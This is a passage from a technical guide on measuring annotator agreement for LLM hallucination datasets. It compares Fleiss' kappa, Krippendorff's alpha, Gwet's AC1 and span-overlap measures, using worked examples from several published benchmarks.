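Chance agreement comes from the pooled labels. The annotators cast 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 votes for "hallucinated" out of 30, a rate of 30%. Two labels drawn at that rate match 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time, so:

Fleiss' kappa = (0.867 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.68

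Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio find that Fleiss chose the name himself, although his chance baseline pools all annotators' labels, as Scott's does. With only two annotators, Fleiss' formula gives exactly Scott's pi, so for the first 100 answers it gives 0.680, while Cohen's kappa is 0.681.

The table of votes also can't be used to calculate a version of Cohen's kappa, because it doesn't record who cast each vote. Suppose one annotator marked the one-vote answer and the other two marked the two-vote answer. Each annotator then marked three answers in total, and expected agreement with individual rates is 58%, as before. If the annotator who marked the one-vote answer also marked the two-vote answer, the three annotators marked four, three and two answers, and average expected agreement over the pairs falls to 57.3%. A true generalisation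 of Cohen's kappa, which Davies and Fleiss published in 1982, gives 0.683 in the first case and 0.688 in the second, while Fleiss' kappa is 0.683 in both.

Recent guides still make the mistake of describing Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's. James (2026) does so in *Counting on Consensus*, though the same passage also calls Fleiss' kappa equivalent to Scott's pi when every item has the same number of labels. The numerical difference is usually small, but a paper that reports only "kappa" does not specify which baseline it used. According to Artstein and Poesio, "kappa" alone usually meant Fleiss' coefficient in language research.

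Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of labels in each category for each item, so different people can label different items. It suits the crowdworker checks of M4FC, in which two people read each article but no fixed pair read them all. However, every item must have the same number of labels. In *FaithBench*, a third annotator read most but not all batches, so a researcher would have to drop some labels or items before calculating Fleiss' kappa.

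### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement. Its general form, as set out by Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, is:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered categories, the distance between two labels is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so Do is the share of mismatched pairs among all pairs of labels given to the same item. In the ten-answer example, Do is 1 − 0.867 = 0.133.

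De is the probability that two labels drawn from the whole pool of 30 will differ. Fleiss' formula in effect puts the first label back before drawing the second, which allows a label to match itself. Alpha draws the second label from the remaining 29. With 9 "hallucinated" labels and 21 others:

De = (9/30 × 21/29) + (21/30 × 9/29) = 0.434

Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.133 / 0.434 = 0.69, compared with 0.68 for Fleiss' kappa. The gap shrinks as the number of labels grows. For the first 100 answers, with 200 labels, alpha is 0.682 and Scott's pi is 0.680.

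For two annotators, with plain categories and no missing labels, alpha is close to Scott's pi. James also states that alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case, but the two differ in the lopsided set of 100 answers from earlier, where kappa is 0.29 and alpha is 0.17.

Two small examples from Krippendorff show how misleading percent agreement can be. In one, two annotators with two categories agree on 6 of 10 items, and alpha is 0.095. In the other, two annotators with five categories agree on 9 of 12 items, and alpha is 0.69. That is slightly higher than the 0.68 for the first 100 answers, even though percent agreement is lower (75% compared with 85%).

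#### Missing labels

Alpha can use items with different numbers of labels. An item with m labels contributes all its pairs, each weighted by 1/(m − 1), so that every label counts once. If one annotator skipped one of the six answers that nobody marked, the other two labels would still form a pair, and alpha would stay at 0.69. If two annotators skipped it, the remaining label would have nothing to pair with, and Krippendorff's procedure would remove it, leaving nine answers, 27 labels and an alpha of 0.68.

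The calculation treats missing labels as unrelated to the answers, which may be wrong if annotators can skip difficult ones. Suppose the dissenting annotator on the one-vote answer had been unsure and left it blank. The other two agree, so alpha would rise from 0.69 to 0.83 even though no annotator had become more reliable. If a dataset allows skipping, its documentation should therefore report how often annotators skipped and on which items.

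#### Ordered categories

Some guidelines use grades, such as "supported", "partly supported" and "unsupported". Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa count a disagreement between neighbouring grades the same as one between the two extremes. Krippendorff's alpha can give larger disagreements more weight by changing how the difference between two grades is calculated. If the grades are evenly spaced, the difference is the square of the number of steps between them, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. If only the order of the grades matters, Krippendorff adds the number of labels annotators gave to the grades in between to half the number they gave to the two grades being compared, then squares the total.

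Treating labels as categories, ranks or numbers can change alpha substantially. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated the challenger on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation took the order of the grades into account and 0.48 when it did not, because most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. In Krippendorff's own example, with four annotators, the same labels give an alpha of 0.74 as plain categories, 0.82 as ranks and 0.85 as evenly spaced numbers.

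Each of these figures is correct for a different use of the labels. If a benchmark later turns the three support grades into a yes/no label by counting only "unsupported" as hallucinated, every dispute between "partly supported" and "unsupported" becomes a complete disagreement. A figure like 0.76 would then make the benchmark look more reliable than it is, and its builders should recalculate alpha on the yes/no labels. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, also gives partial credit for near misses, but it handles only two annotators. With either coefficient, the researcher chooses the weights, and Artstein and Poesio warn that this makes the values harder to interpret.

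### Which coefficient fits which design

Hayes and Krippendorff cite a comparison of 43 agreement measures for unordered categories alone. Most hallucination datasets need only the few described here:

| Coefficient | Chance baseline | Labels it needs | Design it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own label rates | The same two people label every item in the overlap | A comparison of two particular annotators |
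| Scott's pi | Pooled label rates | Two labels per item | One main annotator, with a second on an overlap subset |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled label rates | The same number of labels per item, from any annotators | Two, three or more labels for every item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled labels, drawn without replacement | At least two labels per item, with gaps allowed | Any of these designs, and also uneven numbers of labels or graded labels |

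Alpha is the safest default, since it covers every row of the table. For two annotators and yes/no labels, publishing the four counts behind the coefficient is even more useful, because readers can calculate all four coefficients from them and see whether one annotator was stricter. Rare hallucinations are a problem for every coefficient in the table. Some projects then use AC1, which has a different baseline for chance agreement and is the coefficient reported for MedHal.

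All of these coefficients assume that the annotators worked separately and chose one label per item from a fixed list. Hayes and Krippendorff add conditions that cannot be checked with a formula. The items must be independent, which is doubtful if ten are sentences from one answer that repeats the same false name. The items should also be a random sample, or close to one, of the data whose reliability is in question. Another project should be able to find similar annotators.

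### Why one label per item gives no agreement figure

With a single label per item, there are no pairs to compare. The denominator c(c − 1) in Fleiss' formula becomes 1 × 0, so the calculation divides by zero. Krippendorff's formula drops any label that is the only one on its item, which here means every label. The same happens when several people divide up the items so that each item gets one label, as in *JointCQ*.

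Comparing label rates does not measure agreement. Suppose two annotators each label a different set of 100 answers, and both mark 40% as hallucinated. These rates give an expected agreement of 52%, but there is no observed agreement to compare it with. If both had labelled the same 100 answers and still marked 40 each, they could have agreed on all 100 or on as few as 20.

A lone annotator who labels the same items again does produce pairs, but a coefficient calculated from them measures only stability.

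### Kappa between a model and one person

The same formulas can compare an LLM judge's labels with one person's. The result shows how closely the judge matches that person, which helps in deciding whether to use the judge. It does not show whether a second person would agree with the first.

Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 two different instructions for judging the same 300 answers. When told to flag only contradictions and false details, the judge matched the annotator on 243 answers (81%), and Cohen's kappa works out at 0.62. When told to flag anything the reference did not support, it rejected nearly every answer the annotator had passed, so kappa cannot have been higher than 0.02. Only the judge's instructions had changed, so the annotator's labels were equally reproducible in both cases, and neither kappa measures how reproducible they were.

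A high agreement score may also come from shared mistakes, or from a researcher adjusting the judge's instructions until its labels matched one annotator's. A low score does not show whether the judge or the annotator is wrong. Agreement between two runs of the same judge does not resolve either problem. James notes that models are often more consistent than people but may reproduce systematic biases.

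Counting the judge as a third annotator mixes agreement between people with agreement between people and the judge. Suppose two people agree on 70% of items, and the judge gives the same label as they do on those items and matches each person on half of the rest. The judge then agrees with each person on 85% of items. The average over the three pairs is 80%, although the two people still agree on only 70%. A project that uses both people and a judge should report the two kinds of agreement separately, as *ClinHallu* did.

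## Why agreement figures from different datasets are hard to compare

An agreement figure depends not only on the annotators and their guidelines but also on how common hallucinations are in the data, how the dataset's builders chose the items and what evidence the annotators had. Two projects with equally careful annotators can therefore publish very different figures.

### Rare hallucinations lower kappa

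Here are two sets of 100 answers. In each, two annotators agree on 90 answers, and "marked" means labelled as hallucinated:

| | Both marked | Only first | Only second | Neither | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 |
| Sparse set | 2 | 5 | 5 | 88 | 0.23 |

In the balanced set, each annotator marked half of the answers, so unrelated labels would match on 50 answers. The annotators matched on 90, which is 40 of the 50 matches available beyond chance. In the sparse set, each annotator marked only seven answers, so unrelated labels would match on about 87, nearly all of them answers that neither annotator marked. The annotators again matched on about 90, but this is only three of the 13 matches available beyond chance.

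James calls a low kappa alongside high agreement the "kappa paradox". It is less puzzling if one looks only at the answers marked as hallucinated. In the sparse set, the annotators agreed on only two of the 12 answers that either of them marked. In the balanced set, they agreed on 45 of 55.

Kappa in the sparse set also depends on very few answers. If each annotator had marked one more of the answers the other marked, kappa would have doubled to 0.46, while percent agreement would have risen only from 90% to 92%.

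### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 to deal with data like the sparse set. It uses kappa's formula, but with a different estimate of the chance agreement, Pe. For yes/no labels, with p as the share of all labels that are "hallucinated":

Pe = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet reasons that annotators guess on only some items, and that two guesses between two labels match half the time. He estimates the share of guessed items as 4p(1 − p), which is 100% when the labels are evenly split and close to zero when nearly all are the same. Halving that share gives Pe.

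In the balanced set, p is 0.5 and Pe is 0.5, so AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. In the sparse set, p is 0.07 and Pe is only 0.13:

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.89

The main argument for AC1 is its stability. The change that doubled kappa in the sparse set would raise AC1 only from 0.89 to 0.91. Kappa, by contrast, can be close to zero when annotators check a mostly correct dataset, even if they hardly ever disagree.

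The argument against AC1 is that hallucinations being rare doesn't mean annotators seldom guess. Suppose two people each randomly mark seven of 100 answers as hallucinated. They will agree on about 87 answers. Their kappa will be about zero, but their AC1 will be about 0.85, almost as high as in the sparse set.

The choice of agreement coefficient matters for MedHal, a medical dataset. Its published AC1 is 0.83, but the counts implied by its published percentages give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.15.

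Neither coefficient measures the skill of annotators in a way that carries over between datasets. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of hallucinations and pass 95% of correct answers, and their errors are independent. Only the prevalence differs between these rows:

| Prevalence | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.88 |

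When hallucinations become rarer, kappa falls and AC1 rises, although the annotators are exactly as good as before.

A better approach is to report agreement on each label separately. For "hallucinated", this is twice the number of answers that both annotators marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. The same calculation works for "not hallucinated":

| | Agreement on "hallucinated" | Agreement on "not hallucinated" |
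|---|---|---|
| Balanced set | 90% | 90% |
| Sparse set | 29% | 95% |

In the sparse set, when one annotator marked an answer, the other had marked it only 29% of the time. For MedHal, agreement was about 92% on accepting a label and 20% on rejecting one. These percentages also change with prevalence. For the two equally skilled annotators, agreement on "hallucinated" drops from 86% to 46% as prevalence falls from 50% to 5%. Per-label percentages therefore don't make datasets comparable, but unlike a single coefficient, they show which label is unreliable.

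### Words such as "substantial" and "almost perfect"

Many papers translate their coefficient into a word. The usual scale comes from a 1977 article by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's term |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

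Landis and Koch called these thresholds "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. James notes that the thresholds are not universally accepted and cites researchers who would replace fixed cutoffs with a comparison against a repeat of the same annotation work.

Papers on hallucination use verbal labels for kappa loosely. Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, a dataset of biographical sentences with inserted errors, describe kappas from 0.80 upwards as "perfect agreement", and apply the term to a kappa of 0.805. When two annotators use two labels equally often, a kappa of 0.80 means they disagree on ten answers in every 100. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, call a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 "fair-to-good", although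 it is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale.

Scales for interpreting agreement differ in strictness. Agreement of 0.75 is "substantial" on one scale, but under Krippendorff's customary rule, alpha should be at least 0.80, and values between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions.

Labels such as "fair" and "almost perfect" also don't show the effect of prevalence. Agreement in the sparse set is "fair" if the paper reports kappa and "almost perfect" if it reports AC1. Agreement between the two people who marked answers without reading them would also be "almost perfect" with AC1.

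### Easy items raise agreement

Suppose two annotators label 50 difficult answers. Both mark 15 as hallucinated, neither marks another 15, and they disagree on 20, so they agree on 60% and kappa is 0.20. If the dataset's builders add 25 obviously false answers and 25 obviously true ones, and the annotators agree on all of those, agreement rises to 80% and kappa to 0.60, even though the annotators still agree on only 60% of the difficult answers.

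Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, measured how much selection matters in practice. Their dataset, SHEEP, contains answers to questions about images in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Some are a random sample of answers from five models that take both images and text. For others, the researchers used a model as a judge to find answers likely to contain hallucinations of various types. People wrote the rest, imitating a model and including a deliberate mistake. Within each language, the same pool of annotators labelled all three kinds, with three people per answer:

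| How the researchers obtained the answers | Agreement on whether there is a hallucination | Agreement on its type |
|---|---|---|
| Random model answers | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Model answers preselected by a judge | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answers written by people | 0.57 | 0.63 |

The instructions to the writers probably explain much of the difference. The writers had to make each mistake discoverable from the image alone, without a web search, and include only one type of mistake in each answer. A model's own answers may not meet these conditions. For example, they may include a claim that the image neither confirms nor rules out, such as which country a photographed beach is in.

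Some of the gain may still come from prevalence. For the first column, Mickus and colleagues used a version of alpha that assumes both labels are equally likely by chance, because they knew that hallucination rates would differ between the three kinds of answers. With yes/no labels this equals the old coefficient S, so 0.41 means that pairs of annotators agreed on about 70.5% of answers, and 0.57 means about 78.5%. But two people who each marked a random 88% of answers would score 0.58, and nearly every answer written by a person was meant to contain a mistake.

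The second column is better evidence that the deliberate mistakes were clearer, because it covers only answers that all three annotators had marked. But the writers aimed for an even mix of error types, which lowers chance agreement and so raises alpha in that column too.

The choice of model affected agreement at least as much. On the model-generated answers, agreement about whether there was a hallucination ranged from 0.30 for Qwen3-VL to 0.50 for Gemma 3. It also ranged from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese, but different people annotated each language, so that gap may reflect the annotators as much as the texts. A dataset built only from Gemma 3's answers would have shown much higher agreement than one built only from Qwen3-VL's, even with the same guidelines and annotators.

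### Inserted errors

HalluVerse25 used GPT-4 to insert an error of a given type into a true sentence from a biography: a wrong entity, a wrong relation or an entirely false statement. In one original sentence, a man named Abd Allah has a brother, Utba, and at least two wives in Muhammad's lifetime. In the edited version, he has the brother and wins a Nobel Prize for Physics.

Two native speakers of each language saw the original and edited sentences side by side, so they could find the change by comparing them. They had to label the type of error, or reject the pair if the edit was ungrammatical or contained no hallucination. Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for English, 0.72 for Arabic and 0.81 for Turkish. These figures mainly measure how consistently people categorise visible changes, a different task from noticing a false statement in an unmarked text.

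*Halluverse-M^3* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach for answers to questions and summaries of dialogues. Averaged over the two tasks, kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. Turkish had a higher kappa than English in the earlier dataset but a lower one in this dataset, which had different texts and tasks. A difference of this size between two languages is therefore weak evidence that one is harder to annotate.

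The Persian benchmark *PerHalluEval* asked annotators only whether an item was hallucinated, and again showed them a correct version for comparison. Its AC1 was 0.89 for question answering and 0.91 for summaries. Because a model had tried to insert an error into every item, nearly all the labels were the same. At least two of the three annotators marked 3,829 of the 4,000 question-answering items as hallucinated.

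That count and the AC1 are enough to estimate what Fleiss' kappa would have been. For the question-answering items, the annotators must have marked between 91% and 94% on average, and pairs of annotators must have disagreed on 9% to 10%. Pairs labelling at random at those rates would disagree on 12% to 16%. Fleiss' kappa is therefore between about 0.17 and 0.45 for these items, and between about 0.09 and 0.31 for the summaries.

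The labels can be good despite these low values. The builders wanted to know whether each edit had produced a hallucination, and pairs of annotators gave the same answer about 90% of the time. AC1 is the fairer measure for that purpose. But an AC1 of 0.89 doesn't show that the Persian annotators were more reliable than those of another dataset with a lower kappa.

### Errors that models made themselves

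Chen and colleagues' kappa of 0.46 comes from TRIVIA+, a dataset of 3,224 answers from three models. Each question came with reference material, and the models made the errors themselves. Annotators had to compare every sentence of an answer with that material, which was up to 94,000 characters long. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two annotators agreed.

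The published kappa covers only cases with three votes, so it matters why those cases had a third vote. If annotators had added a third vote only to break a tie, every such case would contain a disagreement, and at most one of the three pairs of votes could match. Fleiss' kappa could then be no higher than −0.33 with two labels, or 0.11 with the four labels that annotators chose from. The published kappa is 0.46, so annotators did not add third votes only to break ties.

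For about a third of the data, two people labelled each sample. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did, so these samples received two, four or six votes. The researchers then removed several weak annotators and had three people label every remaining sample, whether or not anyone disagreed. The three votes behind the kappa therefore almost certainly come from this later round. The kappa is not lowered by a selection of disputed cases, but it probably overstates how well the original group of annotators agreed. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether the kappa refers to single sentences or to whole answers.

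To find more hallucinations for TRIVIA+, the researchers kept questions for which the largest model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer. Hallucinations make up 35% of the finished dataset, and this relatively even balance tends to raise kappa. But the filter also removed answers that closely repeat the reference, which are the easiest to approve, and this tends to lower kappa. Readers can't tell from the published figure which effect was larger.

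These datasets seem to suggest that people agree about inserted errors and disagree about natural ones. Detector scores show a similar pattern, but they are poor evidence about people because a fine-tuned detector can learn traces of style that a human reader would never notice. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a model to detect hallucinations and measured its F1, a score that combines how many hallucinations a detector finds with how often its alarms are right. The score was 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, which contain natural errors.

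### Checking against a known answer

Agreement can also be very high when the errors are natural. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the datasets from the HalluScoring competition for systems that detect hallucinations in Arabic. It contains 14,059 answers by 17 models to 827 questions. Two annotators compared the answers with verified answers and supporting evidence. Cohen's kappa, calculated separately for each model, ranged from 0.94 to 0.98.

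One competition question asks what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. The model answered 1945. According to the verified answer, he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945, so the model gave the right year but accepted a false premise. An annotator who has the verified answer can spot this in seconds. Without it, they would have to suspect the question and look up where Qabbani studied.

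The builders had kept questions that often made models hallucinate, but even when a question is hard for a model, the response can be easy to mark for someone who has the answer. The annotators also had a rule for a common borderline case. If a model gave a wrong answer but expressed uncertainty, they counted it as an ordinary error, not a hallucination.

A reference answer helps annotators less when a response includes details that the reference doesn't mention. Annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues also had to judge such details, and kappa was 0.81. The two projects differed in other ways too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

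The number of categories affects agreement even within one project. For HalluTruthQA, the other dataset in the competition, Alansari and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for broad types of hallucination and 0.80 for narrower ones. Comparing the 0.80 with another project's yes/no figure would understate how well the HalluTruthQA annotators agreed.

### Using a high figure to judge harder material

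The kappas from HalluScoring are good evidence that two people can apply its rules consistently to short answers when they know the correct answer. Vague guidelines or careless annotators would have lowered the figures. But the annotators didn't have to find the evidence themselves, search a long document or decide between conflicting sources. A project that uses the same guidelines for harder material can't assume the same agreement. Annotators of medical answers, for example, have reached only a low alpha.

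The same problem can arise within a single dataset. Suppose annotators agree on 98% of 900 easy answers and 60% of 100 difficult ones. Overall agreement is 94%, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the labels on the difficult answers are much less reliable. If the difficult answers are also the ones that separate good detectors from mediocre ones, the overall figure mostly reflects agreement on answers that are less useful for comparing detectors.

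Dataset builders can make agreement figures easier to compare by publishing them separately for easy and difficult items. Chen and colleagues already have the data to do this, because their guidelines asked annotators to rate each task as not difficult, quite difficult or very difficult. Builders could also group items by source length, subject or generating model, as long as each group has enough items labelled by more than one person.

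## Agreement on which words are hallucinated

The coefficients described so far compare labels on predefined items, such as answers or claims. Annotators who mark spans must also decide where each error starts and ends, so two people can agree that an answer is wrong, and why, but mark different words.

### Why one error gets several spans

When a model had to name the first film David Sandberg directed, it chose *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, which it dated to 1993. It then added a sentence about that film's prize at Cannes and its importance for independent cinema. The right answer is *Lights Out*, from 2016. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*. Three careful annotators might mark the 33-word English translation like this:

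| What the annotator marks | Marked text | Words | Share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong details | "1993" and "Sex, Lies, and Videotape" | 5 | 15% |
| The whole phrase | "the 1993 film Sex, Lies, and Videotape" | 7 | 21% |
| The wrong details and what follows from them | "1993", "Sex, Lies, and Videotape" and all of the second sentence | 26 | 79% |

The first two annotators differ only about boundaries. The third also marked a knock-on error, a statement that goes wrong because of an earlier mistake. The second sentence is about the wrong film, so it does not belong in an answer about *Lights Out*.

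Guidelines reduce these differences but don't remove them. In *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) introduce Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in 14 languages. They told annotators to mark the fewest characters they would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct, and to focus on content words. These instructions exclude "the" and "film" from the second row of the table, but they don't settle how much of the second sentence to mark. One annotator might mark all of it, while another might mark only "This film", because replacing those words with the film's title would make the sentence true.

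Annotators for *MisSpans* (2026), a dataset of false statements in fake news, sometimes struggled to choose between marking one long span and several short ones. The paper acknowledges that either choice is often defensible.

Marking conventions also differ between datasets. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six datasets with human-marked spans and reports that some favour minimal spans and others broader ones. Annotators had marked 3% of the words in the summaries in one dataset, 15% in *FaithBench* and 47% in a third. The third used much older models, which explains some of the gap, but readers can't tell how much comes from the marking conventions.

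### The overlap figure in Mu-SHROOM

Vázquez and colleagues wrote questions answerable from Wikipedia pages and collected answers from 38 models. For each question, they picked one fluent answer that appeared to contain hallucinations or was otherwise worth annotating. At least three annotators marked each answer, and in most languages the same three people marked every answer.

Their agreement figure is based on intersection over union. For two annotators, this is the number of characters that both marked, divided by the number that either marked. Their version works for any number of annotators:

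agreement = each annotator's marked characters, added together / (number of annotators × characters that anyone marked)

Suppose two annotators mark characters 10–19 and a third marks characters 15–24. Each marks ten characters, for a total of 30. At least one annotator marked each of the 15 characters from 10 to 24, so agreement is 30 / (3 × 15) = 0.67, meaning that on average two of the three annotators marked each of those characters.

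A stricter version of intersection over union would count only the five characters that all three annotators marked, giving 5/15, or 0.33. The Mu-SHROOM figure also can't fall to zero. Three annotators who mark entirely different characters still score 0.33, and two such annotators score 0.50.

On the test data, agreement ranged from 0.49 in English to 0.87 in Italian. Spanish (0.51) and Chinese (0.58) were also low, while the other ten languages reached at least 0.71.

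The three languages with the lowest agreement also had the most annotators, with up to 12 per answer in English, six in Spanish and up to six in Chinese. Extra annotators tend to lower the agreement figure even if they are as careful as the first three. When everyone marks ten characters, the formula reduces to ten divided by the number of characters that at least one annotator marked, which can't shrink as annotators are added. If the first three marked 15 characters between them and a fourth marks characters 8–17, the total rises to 17 and agreement falls from 0.67 to 0.59. If a fifth marks characters 20–29, the total rises to 22 and agreement falls to 0.45.

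Vázquez and colleagues tested this effect by drawing random groups of two to six annotators in the three languages. Agreement fell as the groups grew, but the researchers do not think group size explains the whole gap. In English and Chinese, each annotator marked only about 20 answers, and the organisers held no briefing session. The gap between 0.49 and 0.87 is therefore poor evidence that hallucinations are harder to mark in English than in Italian.

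The figure has no correction for chance either, so it tends to rise with the amount of text people mark. One baseline in the competition marked every character. Its overlap score, which equals the average share of an answer that most annotators had marked, was 0.28 in Italian and 0.49 in Finnish. Three people who each marked a random 28% of characters would have an agreement of about 0.45, and at 49% they would reach 0.56. Correcting for chance would therefore widen Italian's lead over Finnish (0.87 to 0.79).

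The competition scored detectors in two ways. The first compared a detector's spans with the characters that more than half of the annotators had marked. The second used the share of annotators who had marked each character. For the three annotators in the example, the shares are:

| Characters | Share of annotators who marked them | Marked by the majority? |
|---|---|---|
| 10–14 | 2/3 | Yes |
| 15–19 | 3/3 | Yes |
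| 20–24 | 1/3 | No |
| All others | 0 | No |

For the second score, a detector gives each character a probability of being hallucinated, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the order of those probabilities matches the order of the shares. A detector gets a perfect score if it ranks characters 15–19 first, 10–14 second, 20–24 third and everything else last. The majority method would treat characters 20–24 as correct text, which discards the third annotator's label.

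A system can do well on overlap but badly on correlation. ATLANTIS, which came first in Spanish, scored 0.53 for overlap but only 0.01 for correlation. The baseline that marked everything as hallucinated had the same correlation score, so the team probably submitted equal probabilities for all characters. Detectors also tended to get lower overlap scores on answers that annotators agreed on less, though the link was modest, with correlations from 0.16 in Italian to 0.37 in Chinese.

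### Pairwise F1 and unitised alpha

Kappa and the ordinary alpha for categories don't suit free spans, because nobody can count the spans that both annotators left unmarked. *ClaimPT* (2026), which covers claims in Portuguese news articles, and *BAIT* (2026), which covers news passages that may trigger cognitive biases, therefore use span F1.

To calculate pairwise F1, a researcher treats one annotator's marks as predictions and the other's as the reference. The result is the same if the two swap roles:

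F1 = 2 × marks in common / (first annotator's marks + second annotator's marks)

The marks can be whole spans that must match exactly, which James describes as the usual practice. The spans 10–19 and 15–24 then have nothing in common, and F1 is 0. Counted by character, they share five of their ten characters, and F1 is 0.50. With three annotators, researchers can average the pairs. The same three sets of marks give quite different figures:

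| Measure for spans 10–19, 10–19 and 15–24 | Result |
|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM's overlap | 0.67 |
| Characters that all three marked / characters that anyone marked | 0.33 |
| Average pairwise F1, by character | 0.67 |
| Average pairwise F1, exact spans only | 0.33 |
| Alpha by character, in a 100-character answer | 0.63 |

Exact-match F1 penalises a one-comma difference between two marked spans as heavily as a missed error, while character-level F1 gives long spans the most weight. Neither corrects for chance, so two people who each mark a random half of the text score about 0.50 at the character level. F1 also gives no credit when both annotators leave a correct answer unmarked.

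For two annotators, F1 and intersection over union can each be calculated from the other, but they put the same agreement on different scales. *ClaimPT*, for example, reports an F1 of 0.54 and an intersection over union of 37% for the same comparison. Readers comparing datasets need to check which measure each one reports.

Unitised alpha is a form of Krippendorff's alpha for spans whose boundaries annotators choose themselves. It treats the text as a continuous line that each annotator divides into marked and unmarked stretches, and measures disagreement by how much text they mark differently.

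A simplified version of alpha treats each character as an item. In a 100-character answer, the three annotators disagree about ten characters. On each of those ten, two of the three pairs of annotators differ, so observed disagreement is 20 out of 300 comparisons, or 6.7%. Of the 300 character labels, 30 are "marked". Two labels drawn at random from these 300 would differ 18.1% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.067/0.181 = 0.63. The full coefficient works with whole stretches of text, so its values can differ somewhat.

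The agreement score depends on how much text surrounds the error. The same marks would give 0.51 in a 30-character answer and 0.66 in a 1,000-character one. A disputed sentence also counts for far more than a disputed digit, even if the digit is a drug dose.

Another weakness is that one coefficient combines different kinds of disagreement. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), annotators marked the parts of court opinions, and unitised alpha ranged from 0.45 for procedural history to 0.88 for background facts. These figures alone don't show whether annotators disagreed about a passage's boundaries or its category. The researchers also calculated a soft F1, which gives credit for partial matches. It was higher for three of the five categories when they compared whole sentences, so some of the disagreement was about boundaries.

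### Agreement at different levels

For *HotelCheckSpan* (Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood, 2026), annotators marked errors in hotel summaries as incorrect, misleading or not checkable. Agreement varied substantially with the level of comparison, and annotators could agree on a whole summary while disagreeing about its spans.

For example, a hotel might have a pool and be 900 metres from the beach, with a summary that reads "Just steps from the beach, with a heated pool". Two annotators might both mark "heated" as not checkable, but one might mark "Just steps from the beach" as misleading while the other marks only the word "steps" and labels it incorrect.

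| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Does the summary contain an error? | Both say yes |
| How many errors does it contain? | Both say two |
| Which words are wrong, whatever the type of error? (soft F1, by word) | 0.50 |
| Which words are wrong, and in what way? (hard F1, by word) | 0.25 |

The gap between soft and hard F1 shows how much of the disagreement is about the type of error. A paper could accurately report perfect agreement if it included only the first row.

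Agreement on whole texts may not even show which categories have the most reliable spans. In *BAIT*, annotators first judged whether each of nine types of trigger occurred anywhere in an article, and then marked the passages. Of the nine types, hindsight bias had the highest agreement on which articles contained it (kappa 0.63) but the lowest agreement on where it occurred (span F1 0.33).

### Rewriting answers instead of marking them

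Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether people would agree more if they corrected the answers. Forty participants each rewrote 15 of the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM, so every answer had four rewritten versions. Each person used either Google or GPT-4o to check facts. A word processor recorded the changes, and the researchers counted every deleted token (a small unit of text) as hallucinated. In the Sandberg example, the participant replaced the date and title and deleted the entire second sentence.

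The researchers then counted the hallucinated tokens per answer, depending on how many annotators had to agree:

| Share of annotators required | Original spans | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195.10 | 269.18 |
| 75% | 87.25 | 225.66 |
| 100% | 30.20 | 156.75 |

Requiring all annotators to agree, rather than half of them, removed 85% of the tokens in the original spans but only 42% of those in the rewritten answers.

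Liu, Chen and colleagues rejected intersection over union as a measure of agreement because it ignores tokens that nobody marked. Instead, they treated each token as an item and averaged the observed agreement from Fleiss' kappa over each answer, then over all answers. Agreement was 0.756 for rewriting and 0.462 for marking spans.

The difference is large, but rewriting may not be the only cause, because the two experiments used different people and tools. Mu-SHROOM's annotators could consult only Wikipedia and were told to mark as little as possible. Up to six people marked each of the original answers, and six people are less likely to be unanimous than four.

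Neither agreement figure corrects for chance, and 0.462 is surprisingly low. Two annotators who marked tokens at random and at the same rate would agree on at least half the tokens, on average. Perhaps some annotators marked far more tokens than others, or perhaps the calculation left out tokens that nobody had marked.

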